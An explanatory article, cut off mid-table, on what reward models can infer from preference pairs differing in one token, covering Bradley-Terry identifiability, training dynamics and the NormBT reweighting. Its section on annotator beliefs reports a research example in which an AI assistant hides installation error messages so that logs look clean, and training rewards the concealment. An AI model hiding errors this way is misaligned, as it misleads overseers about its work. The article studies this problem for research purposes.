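# What a reward model can infer from preference pairs that differ in a single token

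## How reward models learn from pairs, and what a one-token pair is

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number scoring how good the response is. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage in training chatbots and other language models. The language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards responses that score higher. The reward model learns how to score from comparisons, in which a person or another AI model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt.

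A preference pair records which response was chosen but not why. Two ordinary responses to a question differ in content, length, tone and layout at once, so a reward model that has learned to agree with the choices may have picked up on any of these. Comparing responses that are almost the same, in the extreme case two sentences that differ in a single word, narrows the possibilities. It is then clear where the sentences differ, but much harder to determine why that difference made one of them better.

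### From choices to scores

Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the preferred one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's online textbook, describes how developers collect these pairs. Annotators commonly mark a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint. For training, developers then drop the strength of the preference and keep only a binary label, chosen or rejected. In mathematics, they can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one without using an annotator.

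The chosen response need not be good. Lambert points out that both responses may be wrong, in which case the label means only that one was less wrong than the other. Annotators also tend to favor long answers, certain formatting and responses that agree with them, without being instructed to. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert says a reward model has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste into a single number, along with the influence of the annotator's culture and the interface they used.

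Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), dominates current practice. It gives each item a hidden positive strength p, and a judge picks item i over item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Write each strength as e^r, so that the score r can be any number at all, and the formula for two responses y and y′ to the same prompt becomes

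P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A response that scores 2 points higher than the other is preferred in about 88 percent of comparisons, and equal scores give an even chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and a single score can't be read as a probability.

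To train the reward model, developers look for the parameters that make the collected labels as probable as possible. Lambert works through the algebra, which ends in a quantity to minimise, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is about 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points lower. Each training step changes the parameters slightly to lower the loss.

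The reward model is usually a language model with one small layer added. That layer converts the model's internal vector at the last token of the response into a score. The whole response therefore gets one score, and the loss doesn't refer to any particular word or to why one response was preferred.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), showed how to train a language model directly on the preference pairs. They started from the usual RLHF objective, which is to maximise the reward r minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. The language model that does best on this objective gives each response its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r gives β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a term that depends only on the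 prompt, where π(y) is the probability of the response under the trained model and π_ref(y) is its probability under the starting model. The Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other, so the prompt term cancels. DPO therefore uses β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) in place of r in the same loss. This implicit reward measures how far training has raised the log-probability of a response. The method is still in wide use, and *TLRS-DPO* (2026) calls it the foundation of modern preference alignment methods. Like an ordinary reward model, DPO has two texts and a binary label from which to infer the reasons for a preference.

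### Making the two responses alike

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argued that the responses in ordinary preference pairs differ in many ways unrelated to the preference, which makes credit assignment, or working out which difference earned the label, hard for the learner. To address this, they had GPT-4 Turbo improve answers from a weaker model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while changing as little as possible. They used the original answer as the rejected response and the revision as the chosen one.

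The resulting pairs were still far from minimal. On average, turning one response into the other took 1,108 single-character edits, and about 43 percent of the distinct tokens in the two responses appeared in both. For two separate, unrevised answers from the Llama model, the figures were 1,258 edits and 39 percent. In one published example, the revision corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three but also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, and the label covers both changes.

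*Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) describes a stricter procedure from research on text classifiers. Paid crowd workers edited film reviews to make negative reviews positive and positive reviews negative. They had to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed the "worst" scene in a sports film to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The paper also gives a usable definition of "spurious", a term researchers often leave vague. A feature is spurious if changing it alone would not affect whether the label applies. For example, genre is spurious because changing a horror film's genre would not make it a good film.

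A counterfactual pair is made by editing a response to change one attribute while keeping the rest as fixed as possible. In work on reward models, language models now do much of the editing. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses one to add or remove a single property. Because a rewriting model can easily change more than its instructions call for, that model and a second one then grade each rewrite from 1 to 10 on how well it makes the intended change and leaves everything else alone. *DynaCF* (2026) instead neutralises formatting, wordiness or tone in the chosen response, while keeping its content, the prompt and the rejected response the same. It then measures the change in the reward gap, which should ideally be very small.

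A one-token pair is a preference pair whose two responses are identical except for one token. A few lines of code can check this, so no one has to judge whether everything else is "as fixed as possible", at least in the text. Researchers have trained language models on one-token pairs.

### One token, several properties

The idea behind these pairs is what John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic*, called the Method of Difference. If two cases agree in every circumstance but one, and an effect occurs only in the case that has that circumstance, then the circumstance is the cause of the effect, or an indispensable part of the cause. Mill held that two cases are enough for this, though he limited the conclusion to "in this instance, at least", because something else may produce the same effect on another occasion. In a one-token pair, the effect is the annotator's choice and the circumstance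 is the exchanged token.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" One response is "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The other is "The capital of Australia is Sydney." Treat each city name as one token (actual language models may split a name into several). The annotator prefers the sentence with "Canberra". At least four reasons fit:

- The sentence is true.
- The annotator believes that it is true.
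- "Canberra" is the rarer word.
- "Canberra" is the longer word, with eight letters against six.

The last two will seem silly to anyone who knows some geography, but only because that person also knows what people usually want from an answer. The pair itself doesn't contain that information. The list could also include that Canberra is the smaller city and that its name comes earlier in the alphabet.

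Both responses have the same grammar, tone, formatting and number of tokens, so a liking for chatty or heavily formatted answers cannot explain the choice, as it might for an ordinary pair. But the pair cannot separate the properties that came in together with the new token. Mill's method of difference needs two cases that differ in only one circumstance, and whether these two qualify depends on what counts as a circumstance, because they differ in one token but several properties. Natural philosophers had the same trouble with Iceland spar, a crystal that splits a ray of light in two. To find out by this method which of its properties is responsible, they would have needed a second substance exactly like it in all properties but one, and they could not find any.

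Social scientists have faced a problem similar to the Canberra problem when studying people's names. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés and assigned the names at random. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with African American-sounding names. This suggests that employers reacted to race, and the researchers reported little evidence that employers were inferring social class. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, later surveyed 11,530 people, who associated typically Black or Hispanic names with less education, lower incomes and a lower class position. Respondents still perceived a class difference between Black and White names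 when they learned the person's education, though the difference was much smaller for someone with an Ivy League degree.

The survey does not show that the Boston and Chicago employers acted on class, and the finding that the name made a difference still stands. But that finding does not by itself show that race mattered. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) explains that researchers can usually randomise only whole texts, while the effects they care about belong to hidden features of the text that they cannot manipulate directly. In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) similarly distinguish the effect of assigning a text to a category, which may also change other attributes, from the effect of changing one property that a reader perceives while holding the others fixed. An experimenter can replace "Sydney" with "Canberra", but cannot make the sentence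 true without changing something else about it.

### Three questions about the same pair

"What can a reward model learn from this pair?" runs together three questions that need different kinds of evidence.

*What would unlimited data determine?* Suppose a million annotators label the Canberra pair and 95 percent choose "Canberra". Under the Bradley-Terry model, this fixes the reward gap at log(95/5), or about 2.94, and more annotators would only make the estimate more precise. All four reasons remain possible, because any of them, or a mixture, could produce a gap of that size. Mill wrote that repetition guards against mistakes about individual facts. Beyond that, he considered further cases that exclude no further circumstance "entirely useless", and thought one case that does exclude something was worth more than any number of them. Data of a given kind identify the reason if an unlimited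 amount would determine it, up to differences that everyone agrees to ignore. This property is now called identifiability. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) explains that without it, several hidden explanations can fit the same observations, and nothing guarantees that the learned one is the one the designers wanted. Mathematical proof can show whether data identify the reason, but the result depends on the proof's assumptions.

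Even when several explanations fit the preference pairs, a training run produces only one scoring function. Which one it produces depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to favor some explanations over others that fit equally well. Trained on a pair about capitals, a reward model built on a language model that already represents facts about capitals might learn to score truth, even though the pair does not force it to. It might also learn to score word length. Even if the data provably identify the reason for the preferences, a given training run may not find it. Determining what a run learns requires analysis of the training steps, together with experiments in which researchers choose the true reason themselves and can check whether the model found it.

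A reward model may rank the Canberra pair correctly but have learned something about that prompt only. Testing it on unfamiliar prompts shows whether the result carries over, and agreement with the training labels is a poor substitute. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tested a standard Bradley-Terry reward model on simulated robot tasks unlike its training data. The model was right 83 percent of the time for placing objects but only 54 percent for picking them up, which is not much better than chance. Extra comparisons helped the baseline methods only slightly before they stopped improving, which the paper attributes to their reliance on spurious features.

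We can test the Canberra pair further by keeping the two tokens and changing the prompt to "What is the largest city in Australia?" The correct answer is then "Sydney", which is also the shorter and more common word. If a reward model still scores "Canberra" higher, its scores may depend on word length or rarity, or it may not have learned the answer. If its preference switches to "Sydney", length and rarity can't explain the switch. The scores could still reflect what annotators believe rather than what is true, and separating the two would require a question that annotators get wrong.

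## Theory: what comparisons can determine with unlimited data

With unlimited labels, one-token pairs can determine the score of every response of a given length, up to a constant, which is more than the Canberra example suggests. But inferring the reasons for those scores requires assumptions that no number of labels can supply.

### Rewards that lead to the same choices

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) describes a source of data as a function f that takes the true reward function and returns the unlimited data it would produce. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no learner can tell R₁ from R₂ using that source. So f divides all conceivable reward functions into groups that produce the same data, and the best a learner can do is identify the group that contains the true one. Whether that is enough depends on what the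 developers want the reward function for. If optimizing any member of the group would lead to the same behavior, the remaining ambiguity does no harm.

The theorems of Skalse and colleagues concern agents that act in steps and receive a reward at each step. A written response fits this setting if each token is a step and the response's score is the sum of its tokens' rewards. They proved that when annotators compare complete sequences, choosing with Bradley-Terry probabilities, the choices determine the reward function except in two ways. Steps that can never occur may have any reward, and potential shaping can move reward from one step to another while changing the total of every complete sequence by the same amount. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra.", for example, comparisons of complete responses can't determine whether a two-point advantage belongs to the city's name or to the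 full stop when it follows that name. This hardly matters for an ordinary reward model, which gives the response a single score. But knowing where two responses differ isn't enough to establish which token the reward belongs to.

For language models, comparisons also can't determine a constant added to the reward of every response to the same prompt. This constant can differ between prompts, and it cancels in the derivation of DPO. Rafailov and colleagues proved that changing it affects neither the choices between responses nor the best language model under the usual RLHF objective.

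*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference model as a rule that turns rewards into choice probabilities. The paper considers using this rule to label every pair of sequences of some fixed length, infinitely many times. The preference model is identifiable if, for any true reward function and any chosen length, every reward function that fits those labels as well as possible has the same optimal behavior as the true one. This definition allows differences in reward that don't change optimal behavior, so the learner doesn't have to recover the true scores, let alone the intended reason behind them.

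### Percentages and winners

The step from a 95 percent preference to a reward gap of log(95/5) works for any percentage. If a fraction p of annotators prefer y to y′, then

r(y) − r(y′) = log(p / (1 − p)).

A 90 percent preference means a gap of 2.197, and a 60 percent preference means a gap of 0.405. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that choice probabilities are so informative because two different gaps never give the same probability. Someone who learned only which response the majority preferred could not tell these two cases apart.

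Annotators who make mistakes can be more informative than annotators who never do, and Skalse and colleagues proved a version of this. Perfect annotators reveal only the order of the responses. Annotators who err with Bradley-Terry probabilities also reveal how far apart the responses are in reward, because they err more often when the rewards are close.

Knox and colleagues give an example where the distances between rewards matter. An agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. If the prize is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the prize is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe. A perfect annotator who compares the outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the labels can't show which decision is right. Under Bradley-Terry noise,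 the labels differ slightly between the two cases. The annotator would pick the safe outcome over the prize about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is worth 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. This small difference illustrates why Skalse and colleagues warn that their result relies "very heavily" on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data.

Actual labels depart from the ideal in several ways. A dataset with one label per pair records which response won but not the percentage of people who prefer it, so a learner can estimate percentages only by treating different pairs as alike. Unanimous labels also cause a problem. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that an item that beats every opponent it meets gets an infinite estimated score. If nobody prefers "Sydney", the labels show that the gap is large but put no upper limit on it.

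Different patterns of disagreement can also produce the same percentage. The pooled labels are the same whether each annotator chooses "Canberra" nine times out of ten, or nine in ten annotators always choose it and the tenth always chooses "Sydney". According to another survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise choices from annotators with different preferences do not identify how those preferences are distributed, and rankings of three or more responses are necessary. However, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, if the population consists of exactly two groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores, comparisons between all pairs of at least five items identify both groups, except at certain rare parameter values. Five city names in the same slot would meet that condition with ten one-token pairs, but the Canberra pair alone would not.

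### Connecting every response of one length

Take one prompt and all possible responses of n tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens. There are V^n of them. Now draw a line between any two that differ in exactly one token. Every response is connected to every other, because one can replace the differing tokens one at a time, which takes at most n replacements. Treating each word as a token, a path from "It is Canberra" to "I think Sydney" runs like this:

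It is Canberra → I is Canberra → I think Canberra → I think Sydney

Each arrow is a one-token pair. The pair's choice probability gives the difference in reward between its two responses, and adding the three differences gives the difference between the first sentence and the last, though no annotator compared those two. The same procedure works for any two responses of the same length. Setting the score of a single response, say at zero, then determines all the others. That arbitrary choice is the one constant for the prompt.

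Joining N points takes at least N − 1 lines, and N − 1 lines are enough if none closes a loop. So V^n − 1 well-chosen one-token pairs determine every score, and fewer are not enough without further assumptions. With two possible tokens and two positions, that means three of the four possible pairs. With 50,000 tokens and six positions, it means about 1.6 × 10^28 pairs, nearly all of them gibberish. Even the short path above requires annotators to judge whether "I is Canberra" is better than "I think Canberra", a judgment that isn't needed to train a chatbot.

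Comparing more pairs than the minimum tests the Bradley-Terry assumption. Suppose annotators prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" by three to one, and "Sydney" to "Perth" by two to one. Under the assumption, score gaps add and odds therefore multiply, so annotators should prefer "Canberra" to "Perth" by six to one. If they prefer it by only two to one, no set of scores reproduces all three results. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that training then converges to the scores whose predicted probabilities come closest to the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The learned scores therefore depend partly on which pairs the developers collected.

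Pukdee and colleagues also raise a doubt about using a Bradley-Terry model for edited pairs. They show that the model always fits if, for a given prompt, the data-generating process draws the winning and losing responses independently. Writing the winner by editing the loser badly violates this condition, which they take as a sign that the model may be wrong for such data. This doesn't prove that the model fails, because independence guarantees a fit but isn't necessary for one. If annotators judge both responses by underlying scores, it doesn't matter who wrote the responses or how. The concern is more serious when nobody judges the pair and the edited version is automatically labeled the winner.

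With a limited number of labels, error also accumulates along long chains of replacements. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat the comparisons as an electrical network in which each compared pair is a wire, and more labels on a pair lower its resistance. The main part of their error bound for two responses grows with the square root of the resistance between them. Resistances add up along a single chain, so a chain four times as long roughly doubles that part of the bound. Additional chains between the same two responses lower it.

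A more basic limitation is that even unlimited labels on one-token pairs can't determine how reward depends on length. Replacing a token never changes the number of tokens, so the six-token responses and the seven-token responses form separate networks, each with its own free constant. Unlike the constant per prompt, these constants affect how responses to the same prompt compare. A reward model could add 5 points for every token and still agree with every one-token pair, because both responses in a pair would gain the same amount. A language model trained on its scores would learn to write needlessly long responses.

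Knox and colleagues describe the same failure in a task where an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Shifting the reward to plus 1 per step doesn't change any comparison between equally long sequences, but the agent now does best by never reaching the goal. For text, adding comparisons between responses of different lengths would in principle fix this. One such pair with a known choice probability is enough to join two of the networks.

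### When the same replacement helps and hurts

The count of V^n − 1 is so large because a replacement can have a different effect in every context. The smallest example has two slots, each filled with a or b, and these rewards:

aa = 0, ab = 1, ba = 1, bb = 0.

Changing the first slot from a to b raises the reward by 1 if the second slot contains a, and lowers it by 1 if the second slot contains b. This isn't a contrived pattern. Let the first slot hold "Sydney" (a) or "Canberra" (b), let the second hold "is" (a) or "isn't" (b), and finish the sentence with "Australia's capital". Rewarding true sentences gives exactly these numbers:

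| | is | isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0 | 1 |
| Canberra | 1 | 0 |

A reward gap of 1 corresponds to a 73 percent preference. Suppose a learner has unlimited labels comparing "Sydney is" with "Canberra is" and knows that 73 percent of annotators prefer the second. It might conclude that "Canberra" is worth 1 point more than "Sydney", which is correct before "is" but has the wrong sign before "isn't". More labels for the same pair would not correct this mistake, but labels comparing "Sydney isn't" with "Canberra isn't" would.

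No model that gives each token a fixed value and adds the values up can represent this table, because aa + bb would have to equal ab + ba, and here the sums are 0 and 2. If rewards did add up token by token, n(V − 1) pairs would determine all of them for a given length. With six positions and 50,000 tokens, that is 299,994 pairs, compared with 1.6 × 10^28 when nothing limits the influence of context. The smaller number depends entirely on the assumption that rewards add up, which is false for sentences containing the word "not".

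### Learning preferences from swaps

A swap is a pair of objects that differ in a single attribute. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) analyzes how many swaps it takes to learn a conditional preference network, or CP-net. A CP-net describes objects by a fixed list of attributes and ranks the possible values of each. The ranking for one attribute may depend on the values of others, as when someone prefers red wine with beef and white wine with fish. A CP-net contains only rankings, whereas a reward function also represents how much better one option is than another.

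One reason they give for using swaps is that people find them easier to answer. Choosing between two laptops is hard if each has a nice feature that the other lacks, and easier if they differ in only one feature. Using only swaps also loses no information, since two CP-nets that agree on every swap are the same CP-net. And a computer can quickly check whether a CP-net agrees with a set of labeled swaps, whereas the same check is NP-hard in general for pairs that differ in more than one attribute.

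The number of swaps needed depends on how much the attributes influence one another. Alanazi and colleagues measured this partly by the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of swaps for which every combination of answers is possible, so that no answer in the set follows from the rest. For n attributes with m values each, it is n(m − 1) if no attribute depends on another. It rises to m^n − 1 if attributes may depend on any number of others, provided the dependence never runs in a circle. These are the same two numbers as in the count of one-token pairs, with and without the assumption that token values add up. Even if each attribute may depend on at most one other, the VC dimension is 12.5 billion or more for six attributes of 50,000 values each.

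Alanazi and colleagues show that when attributes have two values and may depend on one another without limit, even a helpful teacher who picks the most instructive swaps must present every possible swap to teach some CP-nets.

A learner can therefore determine from swaps which value is preferred in which context, and the number of swaps it needs depends on how much context matters. This doesn't carry over directly to text, for two reasons. The "is" and "isn't" example lies outside the class that Alanazi and colleagues studied, because the better city depends on the verb and the better verb depends on the city. More importantly, a CP-net comes with a list of attributes and a swap changes exactly one of them by definition, whereas the texts in a one-token pair can differ in any number of attributes.

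### From scores to reasons

To ask about reasons, one has to say which properties could be reasons. A simple way to do so is to write the reward as a weighted sum of features, r = w·φ, where φ lists the features of a response and w contains a weight for each. For the question about Australia's capital, take three features:

- accuracy, which is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one
- rarity, which is 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney"
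- letters, which is 8 for "Canberra" and 6 for "Sydney"

Call their weights a, b and c. The feature difference between the "Canberra" response and the "Sydney" response is (1, 1, 2). If 90 percent of annotators prefer "Canberra", the gap in reward is 2.197, so

a + b + 2c = 2.197.

That is one equation with three unknowns, so infinitely many solutions predict the 90 percent exactly. Setting a = 2.197 and the others to zero works, as does b = 2.197 alone or c = 1.099 alone. Mixtures also work, such as a = −1, b = 3.197, c = 0, which describes a reward model that penalizes true answers but rewards rare words more strongly.

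Like the question about Australia's largest city, "Which city hosted the 2000 Summer Olympics?" makes "Sydney" the correct answer. Subtracting the features of "Canberra" from those of "Sydney" gives (1, −1, −2). If 90 percent again prefer the correct answer,

a − b − 2c = 2.197.

Adding the two equations gives a = 2.197, and subtracting them gives b + 2c = 0. The weight on accuracy is now fixed.

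Reversing the swap also makes it possible to measure the spurious part instead of assuming it is zero. If only 70 percent had chosen "Sydney" on the Olympics question, the right side of the second equation would be 0.847. The solution would be a = 1.522 and b + 2c = 0.675, meaning that annotators care about accuracy but also somewhat prefer the longer, rarer word.

The two prompts can't separate rarity from length. If b + 2c = 0, both weights may be zero, or rarity may raise the reward (b = 1) while each letter lowers it (c = −0.5). These effects cancel in any comparison of "Canberra" with "Sydney", whatever the prompt, but other words can separate them. "Hobart" has six letters, like "Sydney", but is rarer. If the prompt is "Name a city in Australia", both answers are correct, so they differ by (0, 1, 0). An even split between annotators would show that b = 0, and therefore c = 0.

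In general, unlimited labels determine all the weights if the feature differences point in at least as many independent directions as there are weights. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) notes that models whose weights apply to all items can be identifiable even when the comparisons form separate networks. The capital question and the Olympics question are in separate networks, and together they determine a only because both use the same a. This assumes that annotators weigh accuracy equally in geography and in sport. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes the same dependence in reward modeling generally, where meaningful comparisons extend only to items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

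A theorem by Skalse and colleagues describes the effect of adding the second prompt. If two data sources leave different ambiguities, and neither source is more informative than the other, combining them leaves strictly less ambiguity than either alone. In the example, each prompt alone allows a plane of possible weights, and the two together allow only the line where the planes meet.

Pukdee and colleagues measure this idea with a number they call connectivity. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. It is zero when some change to the weights would alter scores without altering any comparison in the data. For the two Australian prompts, averaging the products of the feature differences gives a matrix with eigenvalues 5, 1 and 0. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to raising b by 2 and lowering c by 1.

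They also computed connectivity for real data. They trained simple reward models on four preference datasets and tested them all on held-out pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions. The models trained on the two safety datasets had low connectivity to this test set and reached 74 and 75 percent accuracy. The model trained on SHP had smaller reward gaps but much higher connectivity, and reached 78 percent. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself had lower connectivity than the SHP model but larger gaps, and reached 82 percent, so connectivity alone doesn't explain the differences in accuracy.

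One-token pairs can't determine the weight of any feature that has the same value in both responses, because the difference in that feature is zero. Such features include the number of tokens and usually layout and overall structure. Holding a property fixed keeps it from explaining the label, but it also prevents the learner from finding out that the property shouldn't affect the reward.

The result for accuracy also holds only for the chosen list of features. Suppose we add the feature "often appears near the key words of the prompt", with weight d. "Canberra" often appears near "capital of Australia", and "Sydney" near "2000 Summer Olympics", so this feature favors the correct answer in both prompts. The two prompts then determine only the sum a + d, so they can't distinguish a reward model that learned word association from one that learned truth. Reversing a swap rules out explanations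 that depend on the words alone, but explanations that depend on how the words relate to the prompt, such as truth and word association, can remain.

Confusing two features can do harm only if the language model receives new prompts on which they differ. Skalse and colleagues observe that when a reward is learned in one environment and used in another with very different reachable states, the learned reward will mostly depend on the learner's inductive bias.

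### What the annotators could see

The analysis so far leaves out one reason listed earlier for the Canberra pair, the annotator's belief that the answer is true, which is harder to deal with than the others. On both Australian questions, most annotators presumably believe the true answer, so this feature has a difference of 1 each time and we can't separate it from accuracy algebraically. Annotators can't set this belief aside as they could a word association, because they have no access to the truth except through what they believe.

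Lang and colleagues model this problem with an annotator who sees only an observation, forms a belief about what really happened, and chooses according to the average reward under that belief. Standard reward learning ignores the difference between what happened and what the annotator sees. Lang and colleagues prove that, when what happened fully determines what the annotator sees, it recovers how good things look to the annotator. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages by redirecting them. An annotator who doesn't suspect this prefers a clean log to one with an error, so training favors hiding the error.

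The Canberra question fits the same model. Let t be the amount by which annotators value a true answer over a false one, and let them consider it q likely that Canberra is the capital and 1 − q likely that Sydney is. The average values of the two answers then differ by

(2q − 1) · t.

If q = 0.8, the observed gap of 2.197 means that t = 3.66. If q = 0.5, the gap is zero however much the annotators care about truth. If q = 0.2 because most annotators assume that the capital must be the largest city, they prefer "Sydney", and standard learning assigns more reward to false answers even though the annotators are trying to choose the true answer.

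Someone who knew q could correct for it and recover t, unless q is exactly one half. Without knowing q, they could learn only the product, no matter how many labels they collected on the same question. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) review a similar obstacle to learning rewards from observed actions. They report that Armstrong and Mindermann proved several impossibility theorems about using the same behavior to infer both a person's goals and how that person makes choices.

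Even full knowledge of the annotators' beliefs may not be enough to determine the reward. Lang and colleagues proved that the choices then determine the total reward only up to a constant and what they call the ambiguity, the set of changes that average to zero under each belief an annotator might hold. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to suppress errors, so the choices determine only the average value of those two cases. A reward function could give an enormous bonus for suppressing errors, offset it with a penalty in the other case so that the average is unchanged, and still fit all the feedback.

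In four small simulated settings, standard learning never found the best behavior. Learning that accounted for the annotator's limited view found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback left the right answer ambiguous there too. They supplied the correct model of the annotator's beliefs in every setting, which nobody has for real annotators.

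This complicates the obvious test for one-token pairs, which is to use a question that annotators get wrong. Their labels on such a question will favor the wrong answer they believe. The labels therefore have to come from someone or something that can check the answer, such as a short program for arithmetic or an atlas for the capital of Australia.

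## Training analysis: how a reward model updates on nearly identical responses

The Canberra equation, a + b + 2c = 2.197, has many solutions. The starting weights and the way each training step changes them determine which one a training run reaches.

### Which solution training finds

Take the same three features, accuracy, rarity and letters, and start their weights a, b and c at zero. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. For one pair, we can write that regression out by hand. Let d be the model's current score gap between "Canberra" and "Sydney", and let 90 percent of annotators prefer "Canberra". A training step of size η then adds this to the weights:

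η · (0.9 − σ(d)) · (1, 1, 2)

At the start, d = 0 and σ(d) = 0.5, so the middle factor is 0.4. It shrinks as d grows and reaches zero at d = 2.197, where training stops.

The steps get smaller but always point along (1, 1, 2), the feature difference between the two responses. The weights therefore keep the form (t, t, 2t), and the gap is t + t + 4t = 6t. Setting 6t = 2.197 gives final weights of (0.366, 0.366, 0.732).

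Every feature that differs gets some credit, and length gets the most. The two extra letters add 0.732 points each, for a total of 1.465, or two thirds of the gap. Accuracy and rarity each contribute a sixth. This is the minimum-norm solution, the exact solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. That sum is 0.80, compared with 4.83 for the solution that puts all the weight on accuracy.

With these weights, the model scores "Sydney" 1.465 points below "Canberra" on the Olympics question, where "Sydney" is correct. This gives the correct answer a 19 percent chance of being preferred, down from 50 percent before training.

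The split of credit also depends on units. If the third feature counted letters in tens, its difference would be 0.2 instead of 2, and its share of the gap would fall from 67 percent to 2 percent. In a neural network, the split depends on how strongly the internal vectors vary with each property, since nobody picks the units.

The result also depends on the starting weights. If the weight on accuracy starts at 1 instead of 0, training ends at about (1.20, 0.20, 0.40), and the model narrowly gets the Olympics question right. Real reward models start from a pretrained language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that the language model's biases can carry over into the reward model's scores.

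If we add the Olympics pair to the training data, again with 90 percent choosing the correct answer, training from zero ends at (2.197, 0, 0), with all the weight on accuracy. Unlimited labels on these two pairs didn't rule out a reward for rarity canceled by a penalty on letters, but training from zero never finds that solution because no combination of the two updates points in its direction. However, small weights don't show that a solution is correct. If we add the word-association feature, which also favors the correct answer in both pairs, training gives accuracy and word association equal weights of 1.10.

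### How strongly one pair changes the model

An actual reward model has no list of named features. Its last layer, the score layer, computes r = u·h + b from the internal vector h at the last token, which holds thousands of numbers. Write h_w for the vector of the chosen (winning) response and h_l for that of the rejected (losing) one. The score gap is d = u·(h_w − h_l), since b cancels. Differentiating the loss −log σ(d) with respect to d gives σ(d) − 1, and differentiating d with respect to u gives h_w − h_l. The gradient at the score layer is the product:

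(σ(d) − 1)(h_w − h_l)

The gradient's size is the prediction error, 1 − σ(d), times the representation distance, which is the length of h_w − h_l. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the distance distorts training because it can be large or small whether or not the model ranks the pair correctly. Suppose the model misranks one pair by 2 points and the two vectors are 0.5 apart. The gradient has size 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44. If the model ranks another pair correctly by 2 points and the vectors are 10 apart, the gradient has size 0.12 × 10 = 1.2. The correctly ranked pair therefore changes the model almost three times as much as the misranked one.

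Distance has an even stronger effect on how fast a pair's own score gap changes. A step of size η at the score layer changes the gap by η(1 − σ(d)) times the square of the distance. If two pairs have the same prediction error and one has a twentieth of the other's distance, its gap changes 400 times more slowly.

The formula is exact for the score layer only. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound that is also proportional to the distance, assuming that changes to the network's parameters affect similar response vectors in similar ways. To check the link, they measured the correlation between the representation distance and the gradient of the score gap over the whole network. It was 0.93 for Gemma-2B. For Llama-3.2-3B, it rose from 0.68 at the start of reward-model training to 0.93 after some training.

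They also sorted preference pairs into bins with nearly equal prediction error. Within each bin, the gradient still grew with the representation distance. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, the Reasoning category had both the smallest representation distances and the smallest gradients. Many of its pairs contrast a correct program with a slightly wrong one.

Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

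(running average of the distance) / (distance of this pair).

A pair at the average distance keeps a weight of 1, and a pair at a tenth of it gets a weight of 10. They trained two small models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. Accuracy on the Reasoning category rose in all four cases:

| Base model | Training data | Standard loss | NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% |
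| Llama-3.2-3B | Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma-2B | Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% |
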